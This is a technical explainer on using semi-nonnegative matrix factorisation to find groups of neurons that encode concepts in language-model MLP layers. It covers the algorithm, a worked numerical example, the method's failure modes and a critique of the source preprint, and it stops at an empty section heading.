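# Finding concept-encoding neuron groups in language models with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

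## Neurons, features and matrix factorisation

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) approximates a table of numbers using a small set of patterns and a set of weights that measure how much of each pattern each column contains. The patterns can include positive and negative numbers, but the weights are never negative. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied SNMF to the activity of neurons inside language models. Each pattern is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and the hope is that many of these groups match concepts a person can name, such as a weekday or a programming language.

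The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Researchers have long disagreed about which unit these explanations should use. Most current work uses directions in the space spanned by all the neurons instead of the obvious candidate, single neurons. A neuron group is also a direction, but only a limited number of neurons contribute to it.

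### The MLP layer as a sum of neurons

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, through a wide hidden layer whose units are the neurons. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

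Let h be the vector of d numbers that enters an MLP layer with d_a neurons. The layer multiplies h by a matrix W_K, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function σ to get a vector of activations a, and multiplies a by another matrix, W_V. Leaving out constant terms, Shafran and colleagues write this as

MLP(h) = W_V σ(W_K h) = W_V a = Σ_i a_i v_i

where v_i is the i-th column of W_V. Every neuron has a fixed output vector v_i, the same for all texts, and what changes from token to token is the activation a_i that scales it. Two tokens with similar activations therefore receive similar contributions from the layer.

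In the original transformer σ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron could add its output vector or do nothing. Llama and Gemma, two families of models whose weights are public, use a gated design from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each neuron now takes two readings of the incoming vector, and its activation is their product:

a_i = Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h)

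Swish(x) multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x, so it behaves much like ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Llama's gated layers use Swish, and Gemma's use GELU, a function with a similar shape. The gate needs a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the number of parameters constant, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his test model. The gated layers still predicted missing text better than the ReLU layer, but he offered no explanation for the improvement.

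The gate matters for the analysis of neurons because it allows strong activations of either sign, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose the gate reading is 3, so that Swish returns about 2.9. If the other reading is 2, the activation is about 5.7; if it is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream with the same strength. The sum Σ_i a_i v_i still holds, but any method for decomposing the activations has to handle both signs.

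### From single neurons to directions

The sum would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one concept. In the ideal case Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron's activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Neurons are often polysemantic, however, meaning that one neuron is strongly active for two or more distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on each. A single concept may also activate many neurons. A label based on the texts that activate a neuron most may therefore capture only one of its meanings, and switching the neuron off can disturb unrelated concepts while other neurons still encode the concept of interest.

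A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are almost perpendicular. A model can assign concepts to these directions if it accepts a little interference between them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, add that each concept must be rare, because concepts that were active all the time would constantly interfere. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

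Individual neurons can still be meaningful, because the nonlinear function σ acts on each one separately. The neuron axes therefore matter to the computation in a way that the axes of the residual stream do not, and are called a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They ranked the parts by estimated influence, kept the top ones and held the rest at their average values. Circuits built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. With a better way of estimating influence, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. This made the neuron circuits as compact as those built from the learned features that researchers usually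 prefer to neurons. The result is good evidence that neurons are sensible coordinates to work in. It is weaker evidence about what any one neuron means, because the neurons in a small circuit can also take part in many other circuits, and because the result describes 200 neurons acting together.

Instead of single neurons, researchers can study directions, which are lists of weights, one for each neuron or for each coordinate of the residual stream. They call a direction a feature when they propose it as the model's representation of one concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that such directions are enough to represent concepts. According to the hypothesis, adding a multiple of a feature to the model's activations pushes behaviour towards the concept, and projecting the activations onto the feature measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong form of the hypothesis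 covers all concepts. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations that need several dimensions or nonlinear operations. A single neuron is the special case of a direction in which all weights but one are zero. Gerstner and Schütze report a middle position, from Gurnee and others, that interpretable features are combinations of a few neurons and sometimes just one neuron.

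Finding a concept's direction is fairly easy with labelled examples, but without them researchers usually turn to dictionary learning, which represents each activation vector as a sparse sum of vectors from a learned set, the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that does this. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, an encoder turns an activation vector x into coefficients c = ReLU(Mx + b), and a decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = Σ_i c_i f_i, where the features f_i are the rows of M. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ_i |c_i|, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. The dictionary usually holds more features than x has dimensions, in keeping with superposition.

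### Factorising a table of activations

Matrix factorisation also rebuilds activations as sums of learned vectors, but it needs no encoder and works directly on a table of activations. In the invented example below, the four rows are neurons and the three columns are tokens.

| | "Paris" | "wine" | "Bordeaux" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
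| Neuron 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Two neuron groups account for every entry. The "France" group gives the four neurons the weights 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the "wine" group gives them 0, 1, 3 and 0. The activations for "Paris" equal the France weights, those for "wine" are twice the wine weights, and those for "Bordeaux" are the sum of both sets of weights. Neuron 2 is active at all three tokens, so its activity alone doesn't reveal its function. The factorisation divides that activity between the two groups.

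In general, the activation matrix A has one row for each of the d_a neurons and one column for each of n tokens, and the factorisation approximates it as

A ≈ ZY

The feature matrix Z has k columns, and each column z holds each neuron's weight in one group. The coefficient matrix Y has k rows and records how strongly each group is present at each token. The researcher chooses the number of groups, called the rank k, in advance. A table of 10,000 neurons by 100,000 tokens has a billion entries. With k = 100, Z and Y together have 11 million, so they can reproduce only patterns that recur across many tokens.

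Low rank alone does not determine which patterns the factorisation finds. For any invertible k × k matrix R, ZR and R⁻¹Y have the same product as Z and Y, so infinitely many sets of groups fit a table equally well. Choosing among them requires a further constraint.

Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, compared three ways of factorising a table of 2,429 small photographs of faces into 49 basis images. Vector quantisation, which allows each face only one basis image, produced whole prototype faces. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows any mixture with any signs, produced whole faces that rebuilt a photograph by adding and subtracting, so one basis image often cancelled much of what another added. Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which they proposed, allows mixtures but no negative numbers in either factor, and its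 basis images looked like mouths, noses and other parts of a face. They attribute this to the lack of subtraction, which means that nothing can remove a superfluous piece. A basis image of a whole face would add all its details to every photograph that used it, whereas a nose can be used in many photographs without adding unwanted details. On encyclopedia articles, NMF grouped related words, and it put "lead" into one group with "metal" and "copper" and into another with "person" and "rules", much as the toy example splits neuron 2.

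Activations from Llama or Gemma do not fit this scheme, because they include negative values and a product of two nonnegative matrices cannot. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, introduced a version for such data by dropping the sign constraint on one factor. They arrived at it through k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one cluster and describes the cluster by its centre, the average of its members. If the columns of Z are the centres, and Y holds a 1 where a data point belongs to a cluster and a 0 where it does not, then k-means is itself a factorisation A ≈ ZY. Z can contain negative values if the data do, while Y is nonnegative. SNMF allows the entries of Y to take any nonnegative value, so a data point can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

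Ding and colleagues found that SNMF with two groups recovered the same clusters as k-means on a five-by-seven table of positive and negative numbers. Its error was 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, which doesn't constrain signs and gives the smallest error possible with two patterns. The sign constraint added almost no error in this example, but one small table doesn't show how much it would add on a language model.

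SNMF still requires nonnegative coefficients, so a group of neurons can be absent at a token or present to some degree, but never present in a negative amount. This constraint also fixes the sign of each group's pattern. PCA cannot distinguish a pattern z with coefficients y from the pattern −z with coefficients −y. SNMF allows only the version with nonnegative coefficients, so the tokens with the largest coefficients are natural evidence for what the group represents. Lee and Seung's argument applies only partly, because Z may contain negative numbers and two groups present at the same token can still cancel on a neuron they share. Whether the groups are parts in Lee and Seung's sense must be tested experimentally.

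An SAE has the same arrangement of signs, since ReLU keeps its coefficients nonnegative while its features may have any sign. SNMF differs from an SAE in size, with at most a few hundred groups in the experiments of Shafran and colleagues, and in where it enforces sparsity. The penalty in an SAE limits how many features are active at a token, whereas SNMF limits how many neurons belong to a group by setting the small weights in each column of Z to zero.

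Researchers began applying factorisation to language models later than to vision models. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes it as common in the analysis of vision models and reports no use of it on language models. In the same year, Yun and others applied a method closely related to SNMF to the hidden states of BERT, an earlier language model, mainly to study linguistic structure. Shafran and colleagues then applied factorisation to the activations of MLP layers, where each row of the table is a neuron with a known output vector.

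### From a neuron group to the residual stream

That known output vector is what connects a group to the rest of the model. Write z_j for the j-th column of Z and y_j for its coefficient at some token. The activations at that token are then approximately Σ_j y_j z_j, and putting this into the MLP equation gives

MLP(h) = W_V a ≈ Σ_j y_j W_V z_j = Σ_j y_j f_j, with f_j = W_V z_j

So f = W_V z is the sum of the output vectors of the neurons in the group, each multiplied by its weight in z. It is a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can compare it with an SAE feature or add it to the model's activations while the model generates text. In the invented example, the layer's output at "Bordeaux" is the France direction plus the wine direction.

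The map from z to f loses information because an MLP layer typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Different groups of neurons can therefore produce the same f, and only z identifies the neurons responsible. An SAE trained on the residual stream has no z, and Shafran and colleagues count its lack of grounding in specific model mechanisms as a weakness. But the advantage of having z comes as much from the choice of data as from the factorisation. An SAE trained on MLP activations also assigns a weight to every neuron, and W_V maps its features into the residual stream in the same way.

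Shafran and colleagues' central claim is that MLP layers encode concepts in sparse, reusable groups of neurons whose effects add. Sparse means that a small share of the layer's neurons carries a concept. Since the procedure deletes small weights, the interesting finding is that the groups still work afterwards. Reusable means that the same group is active across different texts about the same concept, and that related concepts, such as the weekdays in one experiment, share some neurons. Additivity follows partly from the MLP equation, which guarantees that the groups' contributions sum to the layer's output, up to the approximation error. But the later layers are nonlinear, so the equation doesn't guarantee that adding f to the residual stream will make the model write about the concept the group is named after.

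## Collecting activations and running the factorisation

To apply SNMF to a language model, a researcher runs text through the model, records one MLP layer's activations in a table, and alternately adjusts the groups and their coefficients until their product is close to the table. The choice of text and activations limits what the groups can show.

### Hidden states or neurons

Earlier factorisations of language models mostly used hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next, as Yun and others did with BERT. In 2023 Jourdan and others introduced COCKATIEL, which applies ordinary NMF to the last layer of a text classifier to find the concepts behind its decisions. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) is closest to the later work on neurons because it uses the semi-nonnegative version.

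They studied models that caption photographs, analysing one caption word at a time. For "dog", they selected the photographs for which both the model's caption and the reference caption contained the word. They recorded the residual stream near the end of the model, at the position where it predicted "dog", and stored the activations for each photograph as one column of the table. They then factorised the table into 20 concepts. They could not use ordinary NMF because hidden states contain negative numbers. To interpret a concept, they looked at the photographs with the largest coefficients and at the words that the model's output matrix associates most strongly with the concept's direction.

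With Z for the concepts and Y for their coefficients, Parekh and colleagues minimised

‖A − ZY‖² + λ Σ Y_ij

with Y nonnegative and no column of Z longer than 1. The penalty drives many coefficients to zero, because they expected only a few concepts in any one photograph. Without the limit on length, a smaller Y and a larger Z would lower the penalty at no cost in fit. Nothing limits how many coordinates a concept may use, and with hidden states there is little reason for such a limit, since single coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the computation. Neurons do have one, so Shafran and colleagues put the sparsity in Z and asked for few neurons per group.

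Parekh and colleagues chose hidden states because these reflect the whole computation up to that point. However, researchers cannot attribute a concept found there to particular neurons, or even to a particular layer. Factorising MLP activations gives groups of neurons in one layer, whose input and output weights researchers can inspect, but the groups cover only what that layer contributes. If an attention layer copies a concept into the residual stream and no neuron in the MLP layer responds to it, the factorisation will miss the concept.

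Ecco, an open-source library that Alammar published in 2021, had already factorised neurons. It runs ordinary NMF on the neurons of feed-forward (MLP) layers and displays the tokens at which each group is active. NMF suits a model such as GPT-2, whose neuron activations never go far below zero, but not the gated neurons of Llama and Gemma. Unlike Ecco, SNMF allows strongly negative activations and limits the number of neurons in a group. Shafran and colleagues also tested the groups' causal effects.

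In a gated model, a researcher could record the gate's output, the other projection's output or their product. Only the product reaches the output matrix W_V, so W_V z gives the direction of a group z in the residual stream only if the researcher factorised the products. Each layer needs its own activation matrix and its own factorisation, so the tenth group in one layer has no particular relation to the tenth group in the next.

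### The text

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) describe a dataset of only 200 sentences in the preprint of *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features that researchers have found in language models, and asked GPT-4o-mini for ten sentences illustrating each. The prompt listed the sentences written so far and asked for a different one. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the activation matrix for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 5,000 columns, fewer than its 14,336 rows.

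The factorisation does not use the concept labels, so SNMF counts as an unsupervised method. But the text reflects a list of concepts taken from a catalogue of other methods' findings. The experiments therefore show that SNMF can recover neuron groups for concepts that were put into the data, but give less evidence about whether it would find a concept that nobody had thought to include.

The dataset also limits the groups more directly, because a neuron that stays at zero on every token has zero weight in every group, however important it is on other text. This is because each group, before any weights are set to zero, is a weighted sum of the table's columns (see the update for Z below). For the experiment on weekdays, Shafran and colleagues built a different dataset of 200 sentences about units of time, and asked for more than ten instances of each day and month.

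Concepts must also vary independently of each other. In the invented example with "Paris", "wine" and "Bordeaux", the factorisation can separate France from wine because "Paris" contains only the first concept and "wine" only the second. If "Bordeaux" were the only token, or if the two concepts always occurred in the same proportion, a single group with both sets of weights would fit just as well. With ten sentences per concept, such overlap could easily occur by chance.

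The style of machine-written text can also affect which groups the method finds. Shafran and colleagues give an example from Llama's first layer, a group that responds to "resonate" and its variants in phrases like "captivating blend of nostalgia and innovation that resonates". Chatbots often use such phrases. Llama's neurons may well respond to the word, but the group is probably among the hundred largest patterns because of GPT-4o-mini's style.

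A larger sample of ordinary text would contain many more concepts, but each would be rarer. The algorithm minimises the squared error over the whole table, so its limited number of groups capture patterns that are strong or frequent. A concept that occurs in a handful of 100,000 tokens would have little chance of getting its own group. A small dataset with ten sentences on each concept avoids this problem, but risks having enough groups to describe individual sentences. With 400 groups and 200 sentences, there are two groups for every sentence. If there are as many groups as columns, the extreme case that *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) uses as a bound, each token can be its own group, and the fit is perfect even though no pattern has been found. A low error on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the groups mean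 anything.

### The algorithm

The aim is to make ‖A − ZY‖², the sum of squared differences over all neurons and tokens, as small as possible while Y stays nonnegative. Gillis and Kumar proved that finding the best pair is NP-hard even with a single group, so no known method is both fast and certain to find it in every case. Improving one factor while the other stays fixed is much easier. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues alternates between the two, and Shafran and colleagues add a step that makes the groups sparse and another that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. A pass consists of four steps:

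1. Update Z: Z ← A Yᵀ (Y Yᵀ)⁻¹.
2. In each column of Z, keep the largest p per cent of the weights by absolute value and set the others to zero. This is the winner-take-all step.
3. Update Y: Y ← Y × √( [(ZᵀA)⁺ + (ZᵀZ)⁻Y] / [(ZᵀA)⁻ + (ZᵀZ)⁺Y] ), entry by entry.
4. Divide each row of Y by its length and multiply the matching column of Z by the same number.

The first step is ordinary linear regression. Each row of A holds one neuron's activations over all tokens, and the matching row of Z holds the weights that best predict those activations from the k coefficients at each token. Each neuron's regression is independent of the others, so the algorithm solves thousands of small regressions at once. Because the entries of Z can have any sign, the least-squares formula gives the best Z for the current Y. The only matrix it has to invert is k by k.

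The second step, adapted from Peharz and Pernkopf's work on sparse NMF, reduces a pattern over the whole layer to a group of limited size. Shafran and colleagues used p = 1 for Llama and Gemma and p = 5 for GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Small has a narrower layer, so the group sizes differ less in number of neurons than in percentage.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | p | Neurons kept per group |
|---|---|---|---|
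| Llama-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1% | about 143 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 1% | about 92 |
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 5% | about 154 |

A group of 143 neurons is a small part of the layer but still far too big to read neuron by neuron, so its label has to come from the texts on which it is active or from its effect on the output. The percentage p also determines how much the groups overlap, since a neuron belongs to k × p / 100 groups on average. In Llama and Gemma, that average is one group with k = 100 and four with k = 400. In GPT-2 Small, it is between five and twenty.

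The cut has to come between the two updates. Step 1 recomputes Z from A and Y alone, so a cut made after step 3 would not affect any later pass. For the same reason, a neuron cut from a group in one pass returns in the next if the regression gives it a large enough weight.

Step 3 adjusts each group's coefficient at each token by comparing two numbers. ZᵀA measures how well the group's weights match the token's actual activations, and ZᵀZY measures how well they match the current reconstruction. The coefficient should rise if the first number is larger, because the reconstruction then contains too little of the group, and fall if it is smaller. Ordinary gradient descent would add a multiple of the difference, which could push a coefficient below zero, so Ding and colleagues multiply the coefficient by a factor instead. For any matrix X, X⁺ is X with its negative entries replaced by zero,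 and X⁻ contains the sizes of the negative entries and zero elsewhere, so that X = X⁺ − X⁻. The numerator in step 3 minus the denominator equals ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, so the factor is above 1 exactly when the coefficient should rise and equals 1 when the two matches agree. Every term in the fraction is nonnegative, so the coefficients remain nonnegative without a separate check. The square root makes the steps smaller, and with it Ding and colleagues could prove that the update never increases the error.

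Gillis and Kumar print the formula differently, multiplying out ZᵀZY before they separate the positive and negative entries. In the version above, the denominator for group i at token j is at least ‖z_i‖² Y_ij, which is above zero whenever the group has a nonzero weight and its coefficient is positive. In their version, the denominator can be zero while the coefficient is positive, and the program then divides by zero.

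Step 4 rescales each row of Y and applies the inverse scaling to the matching column of Z, so the product ZY does not change. The factor in step 3 also stays the same, as does the cut, which depends only on the relative size of the weights within a column. Rescaling only prevents one matrix from growing very large while the other becomes very small. Parekh and colleagues need their limit on length to keep a penalty effective, but this method has no such penalty.

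According to the preprint's appendix, Shafran and colleagues normalise every column of Y and rescale the corresponding column of Z. This description is wrong, because each column of Y belongs to a token and each column of Z belongs to a group, so the columns do not correspond. Normalising a token's column would rescale everything at that token, and changing the groups to compensate would also alter the other tokens. The step can only work on the rows of Y, which correspond to the groups.

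The main text also misstates the starting values, with the entries of Z drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and those of Y from a standard normal distribution. The two distributions must be the other way round, because about half of the numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution are negative. This Y would break the nonnegativity constraint from the start, and step 3 could then involve the square root of a negative number. If the pass begins with step 1, the starting values of Z do not matter, because the algorithm replaces them before using them. Shafran and colleagues released their code, and anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers should check how it handles both points instead of following the text.

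### A worked example

An example layer has four neurons and two groups, z₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0, −1, 3). The first token contains z₁, the second contains z₂, and the third contains both.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm receives only this table, the number of groups (k = 2) and the number of weights to keep in each column (two). The starting coefficients are 1, 0.2 and 1 for the first group and 0.2, 1 and 1 for the second. These are roughly right, but each group has a coefficient of 0.2 at a token where it should have 0.

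In step 1, Y Yᵀ has 2.04 on the diagonal and 1.4 elsewhere, and the regression gives these columns of Z:

- group 1: (2.180, 1.090, 0.160, −0.480)
- group 2: (−0.320, −0.160, −1.090, 3.270)

Each is a slightly enlarged copy of the right group minus a small amount of the other, which compensates for the misplaced 0.2. The squared error is 0.174, compared with 30 for the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. Step 2 keeps the two weights in each column that are largest in absolute value, leaving (2.180, 1.090, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1.090, 3.270). This removes the small weights that compensated for the 0.2s, so the squared error rises to 0.957.

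Step 3 then corrects the coefficients. For group 1 at token 1, the match with the actual activations is 2.180 × 2 + 1.090 × 1 = 5.451. The match with the reconstruction is 2.180² + 1.090² = 5.942, so the coefficient is a little too high. The factor is √(5.451 / 5.942) = 0.958, and the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.958. At token 2 the group has no active neurons at all. The match with the activations is zero, the factor is zero, and the coefficient drops from 0.2 to 0 in a single step. The complete result is

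Y ≈ [0.958, 0, 0.958; 0, 0.958, 0.958]

with one row for each group, and the error is now 0.058.

In the second pass, the regression gives the groups (2.088, 1.044, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1.044, 3.132). The cut removes nothing more, and ZY reproduces the table exactly. Rescaling does not alter the product, so it can wait until the end. It turns the first row of Y into (0.707, 0, 0.707) and the first group into (2.828, 1.414, 0, 0), which is z₁ multiplied by the square root of 2. The factorisation has recovered which neurons belong together, in what proportions and with which signs, but the overall size of a group depends on the scaling convention.

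In this example, the two groups share no neurons, the researcher has guessed both k and the group size correctly, and the starting coefficients point towards the correct solution. None of this holds for a layer of Llama, where the error never reaches zero and the result depends on where the algorithm starts.

### Where the algorithm fails

In the example, it helped that a coefficient went to zero in one step, but a zero coefficient can never change again, because step 3 only multiplies it. Suppose the starting coefficient for group 1 at token 3 had been 0 instead of 1. Token 3 is the sum of tokens 1 and 2, so in an exact fit its coefficients must be the sums of theirs. Nonnegative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero, so group 1 would need a coefficient of 0 at every token, and the remaining group can't reproduce the table alone. A single misplaced zero can therefore prevent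 the algorithm from finding the right answer, however long it runs.

Sparse groups can make these zeros more common. If a token's activations point away from a group, the first term of the numerator is zero. If the group also shares no neurons with the other groups present at that token, the second term is zero too, and the coefficient becomes zero in a single update. This can happen in an early pass, while the group is still mostly noise, and the coefficient then stays at zero even if the group later develops into a pattern that fits the token. If a group loses all its coefficients, it can't recover, and the matrix that step 1 has to invert becomes singular. Ding and colleagues added 0.2 to every starting coefficient to try to prevent bad zeros at the start, but this doesn't prevent them later.

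Gillis and Kumar list these locked zeros among their reasons for avoiding the multiplicative update, along with slow convergence. They also point out that an error that never rises does not guarantee that the algorithm is approaching a stationary point, at which no small change to Z or Y would reduce the error. Their alternative updates one row of Y at a time while holding everything else fixed. Let R be the part of the table that the other groups leave unexplained. The best nonnegative row for group i is then

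y_i = max(0, Rᵀz_i / ‖z_i‖²)

A coefficient of zero becomes positive again as soon as the group matches something in R. A pass takes almost the same amount of computation in both methods, since both need the products ZᵀA and ZᵀZY, but Gillis and Kumar report that the multiplicative update converges much more slowly. They found that 100 to 500 passes were usually enough for their own method.

The slowness is inconvenient but manageable at the scale of these experiments. With 5,000 tokens and 100 groups, computing ZᵀA for a layer of Llama takes about 7 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do quickly. Slowness would matter more with thousands of groups and millions of tokens. Shafran and colleagues chose the multiplicative update because the original papers on NMF and SNMF used it, but they acknowledge that it can be limiting. They suggest projected gradient descent as an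 alternative, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces any negative coefficients with zero. This method would also make it easier to add penalties to the objective.

The winner-take-all step creates a problem that neither method solves. Ding and colleagues' guarantee covers the two updates, but not a step that deletes weights. In the worked example, the cut multiplied the error by more than five before the next update reduced it again. If the researcher had kept only one weight per column, the algorithm would have ended in a loop. The regression would recover both groups in full, with an error of 0, and the cut would then remove neurons 2 and 3, raising the error to 4. The update of Y would change nothing and the next regression would restore the missing weights, so the error would alternate between 0 and 4 forever. Because the result is the sparse matrix, the error after the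 cut is the one to use when deciding whether to stop. A researcher who looks only at the error after step 1 will think the fit is much better than it is.

### Choosing the start, p and k

Because the algorithm does not always find the best solution, different starting values can lead to different groups. Shafran and colleagues start from random values, whereas Ding and colleagues start from k-means, which assigns each token to a cluster. Y then begins with a 1 where a token belongs to a cluster and a 0 elsewhere, with 0.2 added to every entry. Two different sets of groups can be equally easy to interpret, so the two starts could produce different groups with equally good scores.

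Starting with a lower error does not always lead to a better factorisation. Gillis and Kumar constructed a starting point from the singular value decomposition whose error equals that of the best unconstrained approximation with k − 1 patterns. In their experiments, it did worse than random values in most cases. A second construction from the same decomposition, which is provably optimal for some tables, did extremely well and often led to the best possible factorisation. They compared only the fit and did not apply a cut to Z, so their results don't show which starting point is best for finding concepts.

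The researcher also has to choose p. At 10 per cent, a group in a layer of Llama would have about 1,434 neurons instead of 143. With 100 such groups, the average neuron would belong to ten of them, and it would be hard to call the groups sparse in any useful sense. The value of p sets the size of every group in advance, which matters for Shafran and colleagues' claim that a small share of a layer's neurons carries a concept. If one concept involves 20 neurons and another 2,000, SNMF will still assign 143 to each, adding weak neurons to the first group and leaving most of the relevant neurons out of the second. The researcher can also vary p during the run. Barez and colleagues describe a similar method for training weight-sparse transformers, which keeps only the largest parameters at each training step. The limit starts loose and tightens gradually, so that training does not fix the network's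 connections while they are still close to random.

Shafran and colleagues ran the factorisation with the number of groups, k, set to 100, 200, 300 and 400 on several layers of each model. They measured how well each group distinguished sentences about its concept from neutral ones. In most layers the scores improved as k rose, which fits the idea that having more groups lets each one be more specific, but they declined in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer, so that the extra groups captured noise.

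That explanation is plausible but untested. The dataset was built around 20 concepts, so even 100 groups would give five per concept. The sentences also contain many other regularities, such as common words, grammatical forms and punctuation, which could easily fill several hundred groups. At k = 400, some groups may also describe single sentences and then fail on new ones, but the same should have happened in the other layers, since they used the same text. The rise in scores elsewhere is ambiguous because the measure is calculated separately for each group. If a concept splits into four nearly identical groups, all four can score well, although three add nothing.

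Choosing k by the scores alone would therefore favour large values even where the extra groups are duplicates. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups, except in one experiment with repeated factorisation that began with 500, and they say that scaling further would take additional engineering. Public SAEs have many thousands of features, and it is not known whether SNMF would find finer concepts at that size or mostly more fragments of the ones it already finds.

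## What the nonnegativity and sparsity constraints contribute

Shafran and colleagues chose SNMF because they expected it to produce parts, as NMF had done for Lee and Seung. But NMF requires both factors to be nonnegative, whereas SNMF requires this only of the coefficients. This weaker constraint alone rules out very few factorisations. The limit on the number of neurons per group rules out many more, but it can fail to separate groups that share many neurons.

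### The cost of nonnegative coefficients

Suppose a researcher factorises a table without constraining the signs, so some patterns have negative coefficients at some tokens. The researcher can easily remove the negative coefficients by adding a reversed copy, −z, of every pattern z. Where z had a coefficient of −2, it now has 0 and −z has 2. This doubles the number of patterns from k to 2k.

Gillis and Kumar proved that a single extra pattern is enough. Given the patterns z₁ to z_k, let the new one be

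z_{k+1} = −(z₁ + … + z_k)

and give it a coefficient of 0 everywhere. All k + 1 patterns now sum to zero, so adding the same number c to every coefficient at a token leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If c is the size of the most negative coefficient at that token, no coefficient remains below zero. For two patterns with coefficients 3 and −2, c is 2 and the new coefficients are 5, 0 and 2:

5z₁ + 0z₂ − 2(z₁ + z₂) = 3z₁ − 2z₂

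SNMF with 100 groups can therefore fit a table at least as well as the best unconstrained factorisation with 99 patterns, but no better than the best one with 100. The gap between those two is small, because the hundredth pattern of the singular value decomposition (SVD) is the weakest of the first hundred and so accounts for at most 1 per cent of the sum of the squares of all the entries.

The extra pattern is the negative of all the others combined, and it works only by cancelling them, which NMF would not allow.

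Limiting the size of the groups weakens this guarantee from k + 1 groups to 2k. The extra pattern can involve every neuron that belongs to any group, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 100 groups of 143 neurons could cover almost the whole layer. The winner-take-all step would then delete nearly all of the extra pattern. Adding a reversed copy of each group still works, because −z uses the same neurons as z, but it doubles the number of groups. Nonnegativity therefore restricts the factorisation more when combined with sparsity than it does alone. A sparse pattern that is positive at some tokens and reversed at others may need two groups, each with its own label.

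### When the constraint costs nothing

Gillis and Kumar also worked out when the extra pattern is unnecessary. SNMF with k groups can reach exactly the same error as the best unconstrained approximation with k patterns if, in that approximation, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations is positive at every token, leaving aside tokens where every activation is zero. Geometrically, this means that all the nonzero activation vectors in the approximation lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin.

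A table without negative numbers always meets the condition, because the sum of the activations is positive. Its best approximation nearly always does too, which led Gillis and Kumar to ask, "does semi-NMF of nonnegative matrices really make sense?" When the condition holds, they convert the SVD directly into an optimal SNMF. They find a combination of the SVD's coefficient rows that is positive at every token, add just enough of it to each row to remove the negative entries, and adjust the patterns to compensate. On the face photographs Lee and Seung had used, again with 49 basis images, the result had the same error as the SVD.

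The amount added to each row is just enough to raise its most negative coefficient to zero, so each row usually contains a single zero. For a table of neuron activations, this means all but one of the groups would usually be present at each token. This factorisation has nonnegative coefficients and the lowest possible error, but none of its groups is a part in any useful sense, so nonnegative coefficients are not enough to produce parts.

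Llama's activations have both signs, so the half-space condition is not guaranteed to hold, but the small dataset makes it more likely to. In tests on noisy random tables with 20 patterns, Gillis and Kumar's construction reached the unconstrained error in 86 per cent of tables with 200 rows and 100 columns, but in only 0.4 per cent of tables with 100 rows and 200 columns. Shafran and colleagues' tables probably also have more rows than columns. A linear programme could test the condition, but they do not report using one.

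Gillis and Kumar recommend adding structure to the factors, for example by making the coefficients sparse so that only a few groups contribute to each token. The winner-take-all step makes the groups sparse instead.

### Hard tables and tables with no best answer

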